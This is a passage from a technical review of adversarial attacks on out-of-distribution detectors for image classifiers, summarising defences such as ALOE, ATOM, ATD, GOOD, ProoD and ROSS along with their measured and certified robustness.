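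They then attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been through adversarial training at ε = 8, but only on CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows how often an attack with the same budget reached its target class, for targets chosen at random and for the class the network rated least likely:

| Starting images | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% |
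| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Random noise | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training had taught the network to keep the same answer under small changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, but not to other images. When the target class was random, attacks succeeded about twice as often from unfamiliar photographs as from CIFAR-10 pictures, and almost four times as often from noise. The differences were much smaller when the target was the least likely class, so an unfamiliar starting image doesn't make every class easy to reach. But an attacker who only wants to avoid rejection can aim for whichever class is easiest.

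Adversarial training on known images alone did not remove fooling images. Noise altered by at most 8 brightness levels still looks like noise, yet when the attack succeeded, the network trained this way assigned the altered noise to the target class with an average confidence of 0.86.

The difference was even larger for networks trained on digits. One, trained to resist changes of 0.3 per pixel, gave the attacker's chosen answer for 1.5% of altered digits, but for 97.6% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures and all the altered noise images. Another, trained with a mathematical guarantee for altered digits, was fooled by 0.6% of those digits but by 72.1% of altered ImageNet photographs.

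Sehwag and colleagues also attacked Clarifai, a commercial content-moderation service, without access to its weights. They started with 30 images of digits, clothing and noise that the service had rated safe. After an average of about 3,000 queries per image, they had altered all 30 so that the service classified them as explicit, suggestive, gory or drug-related. In another test, they printed custom signs that a traffic-sign classifier classified as the real sign they had chosen 95.2% of the time. That attack did not limit pixel changes within the sign, so it came closer to making fooling images.

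### Adding a background class

Sehwag and colleagues added a background class to the CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it with attacks on both the known images and the outliers. Using only 5,000 ImageNet pictures as outliers cut the success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet pictures from 44.9% to 7.4%. Using 5,000 VOC12 pictures instead cut it to 15.8%, so much of the protection carried over to a collection the network hadn't seen. Combining 5,000 pictures from each of four collections gave the best results.

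Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1% with one outlier collection and by 3.1% with all four. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images barely changed.

These success rates count only images that the network put in the attacker's chosen class. If the attack aimed for "cat" and the network answered "dog", the attack counted as a failure, even though the network had accepted a picture it should have rejected. The share of altered images that got past the background class could therefore be well above 7.4%.

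Sehwag and colleagues call their defence a first step. They write that the key challenge is "to achieve robustness against all OOD [out-of-distribution] inputs" and that the field still needs rigorous ways to test for it.

### ALOE: attacks in both directions

An attacker can also make a classifier reject something it should recognise. A self-driving car might mistake a slightly altered mailbox for a stop sign, or reject an altered stop sign as unknown. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), Chen, Li and colleagues tested both kinds of attack together and proposed a defence called ALOE.

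ALOE has no unknown class. It uses the min-max objective above, but replaces the outlier penalty −log p_(K+1) with the one from Outlier Exposure, which asks for equal probabilities across the K known classes. The main tests used ε = 1, a single brightness level. The researchers set a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images and averaged the results over six unfamiliar collections:

| Training | Unfamiliar images accepted, no attack | Unfamiliar images accepted, both kinds attacked |
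|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 4.5% | 99.99% |
| Attacks on known images, no outliers | 67.0% | 98.4% |
| Attacks on known images, unaltered outliers | 10.5% | 88.9% |
| ALOE: attacks on both | 5.5% | 54.0% |
| ALOE with ODIN's score | 4.5% | 41.6% |

Attacking the outliers during training clearly matters, but even the best version accepted two in five unfamiliar pictures after changes too small to see. ALOE accepted 92.0% of attacked unfamiliar images when the known classes came from CIFAR-100, but only 0.7% when they were German traffic signs, which look much less like the test photographs than CIFAR-100 images do.

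Chen and colleagues also argue that a detector should accept ordinary adversarial examples, because a slightly altered image of a frog still shows a frog. Grosse and colleagues had trained their outlier class to reject such images. Rejecting them may be acceptable in some applications, but if a detector rejects every slightly altered stop sign, an attacker can easily hide a sign by altering it slightly.

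### ATOM: choosing harder outliers

The same five researchers used a K+1 output in a second method, *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). They trained the unknown class with attacks at ε = 8 on half of the outliers in each training batch, and didn't attack the known images.

ATOM also selects outliers that the network still has trouble recognising. A network soon learns to recognise most outliers, and one that already has an unknown probability of 0.999 produces only a thousandth of the maximum gradient on the unknown logit. Before each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, ATOM draws 400,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images and ranks them by unknown probability, lowest first. It skips the first 50,000, which may include real frogs and trucks, and trains on the next 100,000.

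The table shows how many unfamiliar images each method accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. For the corruption test, the researchers made 75 versions of each image with effects such as blur, noise and fog, and used the version the detector scored as most familiar.

| Training | No change | Attack at ε = 8 | Worst corruption | Corruption, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
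| Outlier Exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 56.3% | 99.99% |
| Unknown class, difficult outliers, no attacks | 1.9% | 99.9% | 30.6% | 99.99% |
| Unknown class, random outliers, attacks | 2.7% | 44.3% | 42.3% | 65.2% |
| ATOM: difficult outliers and attacks | 1.7% | 20.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% |
| Retest of Sehwag and colleagues' method | 25.0% | 99.98% | 94.3% | 100% |

When training included no attacks, the unknown class was almost perfect on unaltered pictures but useless against PGD. Choosing difficult outliers then roughly halved the number of attacked images that got through. But ATOM took about 21 hours to train, compared with 5 for Outlier Exposure and 2.5 for an ordinary network.

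The retest measured something different from the 7.4% that Sehwag and colleagues reported, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues counted every accepted image, whichever known class it went to. They also used another network design and drew 5,000 outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The small number of outliers may explain much of the failure, because an unknown class trained on 100,000 random outliers per pass let through 44.3%. However, that version also left the known images unaltered during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of outliers.

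### A harder test in 2022

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that most earlier tests were too easy. Some allowed only tiny changes to the images, some altered only the unfamiliar images, and some attacked the classifier's label instead of the score used to accept or reject an image.

The attack's target makes a large difference. One earlier defence, OSAD, ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones 81.3% of the time when the attack was designed to change the label, but only 54.4% of the time when it was designed to change the detection score. The results tables report this ranking score as a fraction, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

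Azizmalayeri and colleagues then attacked the detection score directly at ε = 8, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and eight unfamiliar collections:

| Method | No attack | Known images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with a distance score | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ALOE | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
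| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

When both kinds of image were attacked, ATOM ranked them the wrong way round 93% of the time. ATOM never trained against attacks on known images, so its result on those is unsurprising. Its 0.447 on attacked unfamiliar images is more concerning, because ATOM was designed for this case and had scored 0.889 in its own tests. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 and used different unfamiliar images, and either change could explain part of the drop.

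The last row is the paper's own method, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD). It has no K+1 output. A network that already resists small changes turns each picture into a list of features, and a separate network, the discriminator, classifies those features as familiar or unfamiliar. The discriminator trains on three sources: attacked known images, attacked food photographs as outliers, and artificial features from a generator trained to make the discriminator classify them as familiar.

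The features matter more than the discriminator's own adversarial training. When both kinds of image were attacked, the score fell from 0.693 to 0.511 if the discriminator was trained without attacks, and to 0.029 if the features came from an ordinary network. An extra output that relies on fragile features probably has the same problem, because an attacker can change those features.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to show why it is hard to defend both known points and outliers. Attacking known points during training pushes the boundary away from them, while attacking outliers pulls it back towards the known points. If the two groups are closer together than twice the attack budget, no boundary can protect both completely.

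ATD was a large improvement, but at 0.693 it still ranked almost one pair in three wrongly. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it scored 0.553, barely better than guessing.

### Newer defences without outlier data

*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) drops both the unknown class and the outlier data. Its method, SaGD, trains on attacked images of the known classes and groups each class tightly in two curved spaces, one shaped like a sphere and the other suited to tree-like hierarchies. Because adversarial training tends to make the training penalty very uneven, SaGD also favours weights for which small adjustments hardly change that penalty. It treats a new image as unfamiliar if the image lies too far from its nearest neighbours among the training images.

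With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, SaGD accepted 22.5% of unaltered unfamiliar images. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, it accepted 32.2%, compared with 48.0% for ATD. SaGD's ranking score under this attack was 0.930, and ATD's was 0.839. On CIFAR-100, SaGD accepted about half of the unfamiliar images, averaged over six tests, one without an attack and five with different attacks.

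These numbers are probably too favourable. The attacks come from a general toolbox for fooling classifiers, and Li, Chang and Chen don't describe adapting them to SaGD's distance score. Their tests also gave ATOM a ranking score of 0.726 under PGD, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues got 0.067 with the same known classes and budget. Such a large gap probably means that Li, Chang and Chen used a weaker PGD attack.

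SaGD also depends heavily on the attack used in training. The best version was trained on an attack called Jitter. When the researchers used PGD instead, the detector accepted 86.6% of unfamiliar pictures that nobody had attacked.

*HALO* (2025) describes another defence, which trains a network to resist attacks on its labels and on its detection score at the same time. Its tests include attackers of different strengths and images made to attack other networks.

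### Fooling images outside the training budget

All the defences that use outliers train the network in small neighbourhoods around chosen pictures, but a fooling image can lie outside all of them.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. At ε = 8, each value can move within a band at most 16 levels wide, or 6.3% of the range, so the neighbourhood of one picture fills at most 0.063³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the space of possible images. Attacking every picture in 80 Million Tiny Images would cover no more than about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁶ of that space. Networks do generalise beyond the neighbourhoods they train on, as the VOC12 result shows, but the training objective doesn't control how they behave farther away.

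ATOM lost most of its protection in the corruption tests. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it accepted 38.7% of unfamiliar pictures after an attack at ε = 8, but 93.2% after the worst of the 75 corruptions. Choosing the worst one requires only the detector's scores, not its weights. With house numbers as the known classes, ATOM accepted 7.0% of attacked pictures, but 96.3% when a corruption came before the attack. Many corruptions change pixels by far more than 8 levels, but people can usually still see that the picture shows something unfamiliar.

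A larger budget doesn't easily solve the problem, because at some point the attack can turn an outlier into a real picture of a known class. Training would then require the network to label a recognisable frog "unknown", and the two terms of the objective would conflict.

The same difficulty applies when models such as CLIP use extra captions to reject images. The fooling image that Freiberger and colleagues made for ten painting titles scored about 0.54 with each title. If a developer added 10,000 captions for unwanted things and the image scored 0.30 with every one, a single painting title would still be about 2.6 million times as probable as all the extra captions together, under CLIP's usual scaling. If some extra captions scored higher, an attacker who knew those captions could lower their scores by including them in the search for a fooling image.

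### When the search draws a recognisable object

Adversarial training may also help by changing what an attacker has to produce. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier, then used gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done with AlexNet. The search produced pictures with recognisable animals and objects instead of static. It could also turn a rough sketch of an animal into something like a photograph and put stripes on a horse.

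The likely reason is that a network trained to keep its answer under any change within the budget can't rely on faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels. It has to use larger features, such as eyes and fur, so following the gradient adds those features to the picture.

Other researchers saw the same contrast. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) compared attacks on three networks, allowing large changes to each image. The altered images resembled the target class when the network had adversarial training or averaged its answers over noisy copies of the input, but not when it had ordinary training. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applied the effect by using a robust classifier to steer an image generator towards a chosen class.

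Attacks on outliers may strengthen the effect. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained a network on attacked known images and attacked outliers, requiring it to spread its probability evenly for the outliers. They argue that the outliers teach the network not to change its confidence because of spurious features, and that this carries over to known images. A network trained against attacks only on outliers still classified 52.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attacks that changed each image by up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance.

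These results don't rule out fooling images for robust networks. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues started from random images with the average colours and pixel correlations of that class's photographs, and they limited how far the search could move. Sehwag and colleagues started from plain noise and fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with images that still looked like noise. Schott and colleagues had also found unrecognisable images that an adversarially trained digit network accepted with 90% confidence.

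Robust networks can still rely on the wrong cues. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, the search sometimes changed the background instead of the animal. They suggest that a network can solve a simple task without learning enough about the object itself, and that larger datasets would help. Robust training also gave their ImageNet classifier more meaningful features but left it only 45% accurate.

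Automatic measures can't settle whether the images are convincing. The images had an Inception Score of 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score rewards varied images that another classifier labels confidently. They did much worse on a measure of distance from real photographs, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers, so the Inception Score may be inflated.

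If gradient ascent produces a picture that people would also call a dog, "dog" is a reasonable answer and the picture isn't a fooling image. A high success rate for gradient ascent then no longer proves that a classifier is easy to fool. Researchers would have to show the accepted images to people who can answer "none of these", and count only the images those people reject. An unknown class would pass this test if an image could avoid being labelled unknown only by showing a recognisable member of a known class.

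## 2019 to 2026: proven limits on confidence for unknown inputs

A proof gives an upper bound on a classifier's confidence for every image in a stated region, including images that no attack has found. The true maximum lies between that bound and the highest confidence that attacks have reached in the region.

The difference matters because attacks on unfamiliar images can fail even when the defence is weak. Training on outliers often makes a network's output flat around them, sometimes so flat that the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published CIFAR-10 version of ATOM again, using several kinds of search and many starting points. They let each pixel change by at most 0.01, about a third of the limit used in ATOM's training. ATOM's ranking score against altered house numbers was 8.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues had measured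 88.9% with the full limit.

Three methods from the University of Tübingen replace this kind of testing with proofs. Like Outlier Exposure, they spread the probability evenly over the K known classes when an image is unfamiliar, rather than using a separate unknown output. The proofs bound how far above 1/K the confidence can rise.

### CCU: density models that take over far from the data

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, set out to repair the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), combines an ordinary network with two density models, one for the known images and one for the outliers:

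p(y | x) = [r_y(x) · p_in(x) + (λ/K) · p_out(x)] / [p_in(x) + λ · p_out(x)]

Here r_y(x) is the network's own softmax probability for class y, and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to known images, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The formula returns roughly the network's own probability where p_in is much larger than p_out, and 1/K where p_out is much larger. It changes the network's confidence without changing which class has the highest probability.

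Each density model is a sum of 100 bell curves. Training keeps every outlier curve at least twice as wide as the widest curve for the known images. A bell curve of width s falls as exp(−d²/2s²) with distance d from its center, so the narrower curves approach zero faster, and far enough out the outlier density p_out must dominate.

Suppose each image consists of ten measurements, and the density models for known images and outliers are single bell curves with the same centre. The standard deviation is 1 for the known images and 2 for the outliers, so p_in/p_out = 2¹⁰ · exp(−3d²/8), where d is the distance from the centre. There are ten classes, and the network gives its top class a probability of 0.99 for every input.

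| Distance from the centre | p_in / p_out | Network's confidence | CCU's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (typical of known images) | 35 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.0014 | 0.99 | 0.101 |

Meinke and Hein proved that this always happens far enough from the training data. For any small number η, they give an explicit distance beyond which no class can have a probability above (1 + η)/K, whatever network supplies r_y.

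They also proved a ceiling on confidence for a whole ball of images, calculated from the highest value p_in could have anywhere in the ball and the lowest value p_out could have. In the example, a ball of radius 1 centred at distance 8 gets a ceiling of 0.1005. With radius 2 the ceiling rises to 0.83, although the true maximum is still about 0.101, because the highest p_in and the lowest p_out occur on opposite sides of the ball. A high ceiling may therefore result from a loose calculation rather than a weak classifier.

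Meinke and Hein took 200 images of random noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K, or 11% with ten classes. They then ran attacks inside these balls on CCU and nine other methods, counting an attack as successful if it pushed confidence above the median for real test images. On all five sets of known classes, attacks always succeeded against an ordinary network and Outlier Exposure, and never against CCU. Attacks succeeded at most 3.5% of the time against a network trained with attacks on the outliers, but that network has no proven limit on its confidence.

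CCU reduced accuracy only slightly on most datasets. Its error rate was 5.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network, and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 23.3%. However, it also gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11%, so a threshold at that level would reject them.

The guarantee depends heavily on CCU's distance measure, which magnifies differences in directions where the known images hardly vary. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so static is very far from the photographs by this measure. Smooth patterns like many of the CPPN images are probably much closer, and bell curves are too crude to separate them from photographs. The guarantee disappears for the usual attack, which limits the change to each pixel. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), which introduced the next method,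 converted CCU's balls to this kind of limit and found no useful ceiling on confidence, even around noise.

### GOOD: carrying intervals through the network

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) prove an upper limit on the classifier's confidence for every image that differs from a given outlier by at most ε per pixel. Their method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation. The calculation starts with the range of values an attacker could give each pixel, then works out a range for every unit in the next layer, and so on up to the logits.

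Take an image of two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, with ε = 0.1, and a network with two ReLU units and two classes:

| Quantity | Value for the original image | Range under attack |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| A = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| B = max(0, −x₁ + x₂ + 0.2) | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lead of class 1 = 2A + 4B | 0.6 | 0 to 1.6 |

The top of A's range comes from the highest x₁ and the lowest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight. The bottom comes from the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂. A lead of at most 1.6 limits the confidence to 0.83 for any attack within the budget.

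The bound is correct but higher than necessary. A reaches 0.6 only when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and B reaches 0.1 only in the opposite case, so they cannot reach these values together. The real maximum lead is 1.2, which gives a confidence of 0.77. Each layer can make the bound looser, so the method needs fairly shallow networks.

With more classes, GOOD computes an upper limit on how far each class's logit can exceed every other's. If u is the largest of these limits, the penalty for an outlier is log(u²/2 + 1), which training reduces by making the logits nearly equal throughout the ball. Without the logarithm, this penalty would outweigh the one for known images early in training, when u can be very large. Even with the logarithm, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to increase ε gradually.

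They measured the result with a guaranteed ranking score, which is the chance that the classifier's confidence on a random known image exceeds its proven limit for a random unfamiliar one. A method without a proof scores zero. A score below 50% can still be informative because the comparison assumes the worst case for every unfamiliar image.

With house numbers as the known classes and ε = 0.03, the guaranteed score was at least 97.3% on all four unfamiliar collections in the main test. Accuracy was 96.3%, slightly above the ordinary network's 95.5%. A network trained by interval bounds to resist attacks on the house numbers reached only 85.2% accuracy, even with an ε a third as large. Guaranteeing low confidence around unfamiliar images therefore seems much easier to do without losing accuracy than guaranteeing the right answer around known ones, at least when the two look very different.

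On MNIST, GOOD's ranking score against handwritten letters was 99.0% without an attack, even though it had trained on photographs as outliers. An attack with ε = 0.3 lowered the score to 53.8%, and the guaranteed minimum was only 3.3%, so the true worst case could be anywhere between those two figures.

On CIFAR-10, training for a low confidence ceiling around every outlier made the network worse at detecting unaltered outliers. Its ranking score against unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary network. The outlier data still contained some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and the network could only give those a low ceiling by also lowering its confidence in real members of the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case penalty to only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch. This raised the score to 85.6%, with a guarantee of 42.3%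 at ε = 0.01.

This version was 90.1% accurate, the same as an ordinary network with the same design. But deeper networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10, so the method loses accuracy by requiring a shallow one. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

### ProoD: a certified detector beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke and colleagues avoided this cost by separating the part that needs a proof from the part that names objects. Their method, ProoD, has a small detector that estimates q(x), the probability that an image is familiar, and an ordinary deep classifier with probabilities r_y(x). It combines them by the formula that also describes a perfect Outlier Exposure network:

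p(y | x) = q(x) · r_y(x) + (1 − q(x))/K

This is CCU's formula with a trained detector in place of the density models. Because r_y can never exceed 1, the confidence anywhere in a ball is at most

1/K + ((K − 1)/K) · (largest q in the ball)

With ten classes and q no higher than 0.2, confidence can't exceed 0.28, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain. Only the detector needs interval bounds, so the classifier can have any design. The five-layer detector trains on ordinary known images and on the worst case within 0.01 per pixel of each outlier. Developers then freeze the detector and train the classifier with Outlier Exposure.

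The detector also removes the overconfidence far from the data. Its last hidden layer has ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, and training keeps the weights from these units to the final score negative. If someone multiplies an image's pixel values by an ever larger factor and at least one unit's output keeps growing, the score falls towards minus infinity, q approaches 0 and confidence approaches 1/K. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which no unit's output keeps growing, and found none.

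On its own, the detector gives too many real images a low q, because it trains as if half of all images were outliers under attack. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to its score, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by exp(Δ). For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, a factor of about 20. This weakens the guarantee considerably. If the largest q was 0.2, it becomes 0.83, and the ceiling on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

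They compared the methods with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, house numbers as the unfamiliar images and ε = 0.01. The last column uses a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Accuracy | Ranking score, no attack | Ranking score, attacked | Guaranteed ranking score | Attacked house numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% | 100% |
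| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% | 100% |
| ATOM, retrained | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% | 100% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 48.8% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% | 100% |

ProoD kept the accuracy of an ordinary network and had the best guarantee. Its attacked and guaranteed scores are less than a point apart, so a stronger attack could lower the attacked score by less than a point. The guarantee held up fairly well for changes three times as large as the training budget, at 46.9%. It was weaker with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, ranging from 9.0% to 22.5% in the main tests. On larger ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal, it ranged from 52.7% to 67.4%.

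But the last column shows that ProoD gave no protection at the usual threshold. The ranking score counts it as a success when an altered house number, held to a confidence of at most 0.85, ranks below a frog at 0.99. A threshold that keeps 95% of the known images, however, has to be low enough to accept those the classifier is unsure about, and every altered house number passed it too. To rely on the ceiling, a developer would have to set the threshold above 0.85 and reject every known image with a lower confidence. GOOD accepted only about half of the altered house numbers at the 95% threshold, but it guaranteed no protection there either, because its proof couldn't rule out a rate of 100%.

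### Smoothing measures robustness without proving it

Another way to steady a detector is to average out small changes with random noise. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a method called ROSS that works on a finished network and needs no outlier data. It makes 25 noisy copies of an image and computes an existing detection score for each. The median of these scores, S, replaces the original score, and the typical distance from the median, m, measures how unstable the score is. The final score is

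min(S, T) + max(0, S − T) · (1 + λ/m)

T is a level that 95% of known images exceed, and λ sets the size of a bonus for stability. Only images with a median above T can get the bonus. Without this condition, an image with a low but very stable score would get it too.

On CIFAR-10, an attack of 8 brightness levels on the unfamiliar images reduced one existing detector's ranking score to 17.9%. Adding ROSS raised the score under attack to 58.8%, but 82% of the altered images still got past a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. More noise made ROSS more robust only up to a point and always worsened detection without an attack. With another detector, raising the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the score under this attack from 18.9% to 54.3% but lowered the score without an attack from 91.2% to 84.7%.

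Stoica and colleagues measured these results but did not prove an upper limit. Their main attacks target the original score without the smoothing. An attack on ROSS itself, tested with a budget of 4 levels, did slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to random noise, which makes the gradient harder to estimate. But an attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the simpler attack, so the attack on ROSS probably searched poorly, and a better search might lower the scores further.

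Smoothing can support proofs in other settings. If the noise is Gaussian, an attack that moves an image by a Euclidean distance D can't raise the true median score above a certain percentile of the original image's noisy scores. That percentile depends on D divided by the noise level. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives D = 1.74. If the noise level is 0.1, the ratio is about 17, and the percentile is so close to 100 that the limit would be useless. A useful proof would need much smaller changes to the image or much more noise.

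### Rejecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

All these guarantees concern unfamiliar images. An unknown output gives only limited help with altered pictures of known classes. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector reliable against changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that has no reject option and is equally reliable against changes of size ε/2.

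Suppose a detector labels an unaltered image of a frog correctly and, for any version changed by at most 8 levels, answers either "frog" or "reject". An attacker now changes the image by 4 levels. The new classifier runs the detector and keeps its answer unless that answer is "reject". In that case, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of the attacked image for one the detector accepts. The search always finds one, because the original is within that range. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the detector must label it "frog".

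Conversely, a classifier that resists changes of 4 levels can be turned into a detector that resists changes of 8. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within 4 levels of it. An image 8 levels from the frog has a midpoint within 4 levels of both. The classifier labels the midpoint "frog", so the detector must either answer "frog" or reject the image.

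The result applies only to a true distance, in which a direct route is never longer than a detour. This excludes measures such as the size of a sticker placed on an image. The search also takes an impractical amount of computing for a deep network, so the proof doesn't give developers a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that the proof is still a good test of plausibility, because robust classification seems to be limited by training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data.

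Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One of the 12 was Grosse and colleagues' outlier class. Its MNIST results implied a classifier with at least 98% accuracy under changes of 0.25 per pixel, while the best classifier Tramèr tested reached 94%. Most of the 14 papers had used fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

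Proven results closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one certified detector was reliable on 37% of images when pixel values could change by up to 8 levels, and a certified classifier was reliable on 39% when they could change by up to 4. A reject option therefore seems to only about double the size of change a system can withstand.

The theorem doesn't apply to unfamiliar images, because its construction needs an accepted original image nearby. When the known classes are animals and vehicles, a good detector should accept nothing near an image of a house number. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out GOOD's strong guarantees on easy tasks.

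### Fooling images between the guaranteed regions

These guarantees would not cover most of the fooling images of 2014. ProoD's guarantee for distant inputs applies as brightness grows without limit, but those images stayed within the normal pixel range. The balls that GOOD and ProoD use in training extend only 0.01 to 0.03 per pixel from a CIFAR-sized outlier, and a fooling image needn't be near any outlier. CCU's confidence ceilings cover larger regions around static, but they don't guarantee low confidence on smooth patterns within the pixel range.

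Meinke and colleagues' results show that this gap is real. One of their test collections was smooth noise, which looks like coloured blotches and belongs to no known class. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known images, ProoD's certified detector on its own accepted 96.6% of the unaltered noise images with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, and all of them with CIFAR-100 or the ImageNet animals. On CIFAR-10, the complete system rejected all the unaltered noise images, so the uncertified classifier must have been responsible for the rejections. When an attack changed the images by at most 0.01 per pixel, the complete system accepted all of them.

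Using larger balls can't rule out all fooling images, because the balls eventually include real pictures of the known classes. A ball of radius 0.5 around a plain grey picture contains every valid image. To exclude all fooling images, a proof would need a region containing every image that people would call "none of these" and no images of the known classes. Nobody has a mathematical description of that region, and such a description would already separate unknown images from known ones, which is what the classifier is meant to learn from examples.
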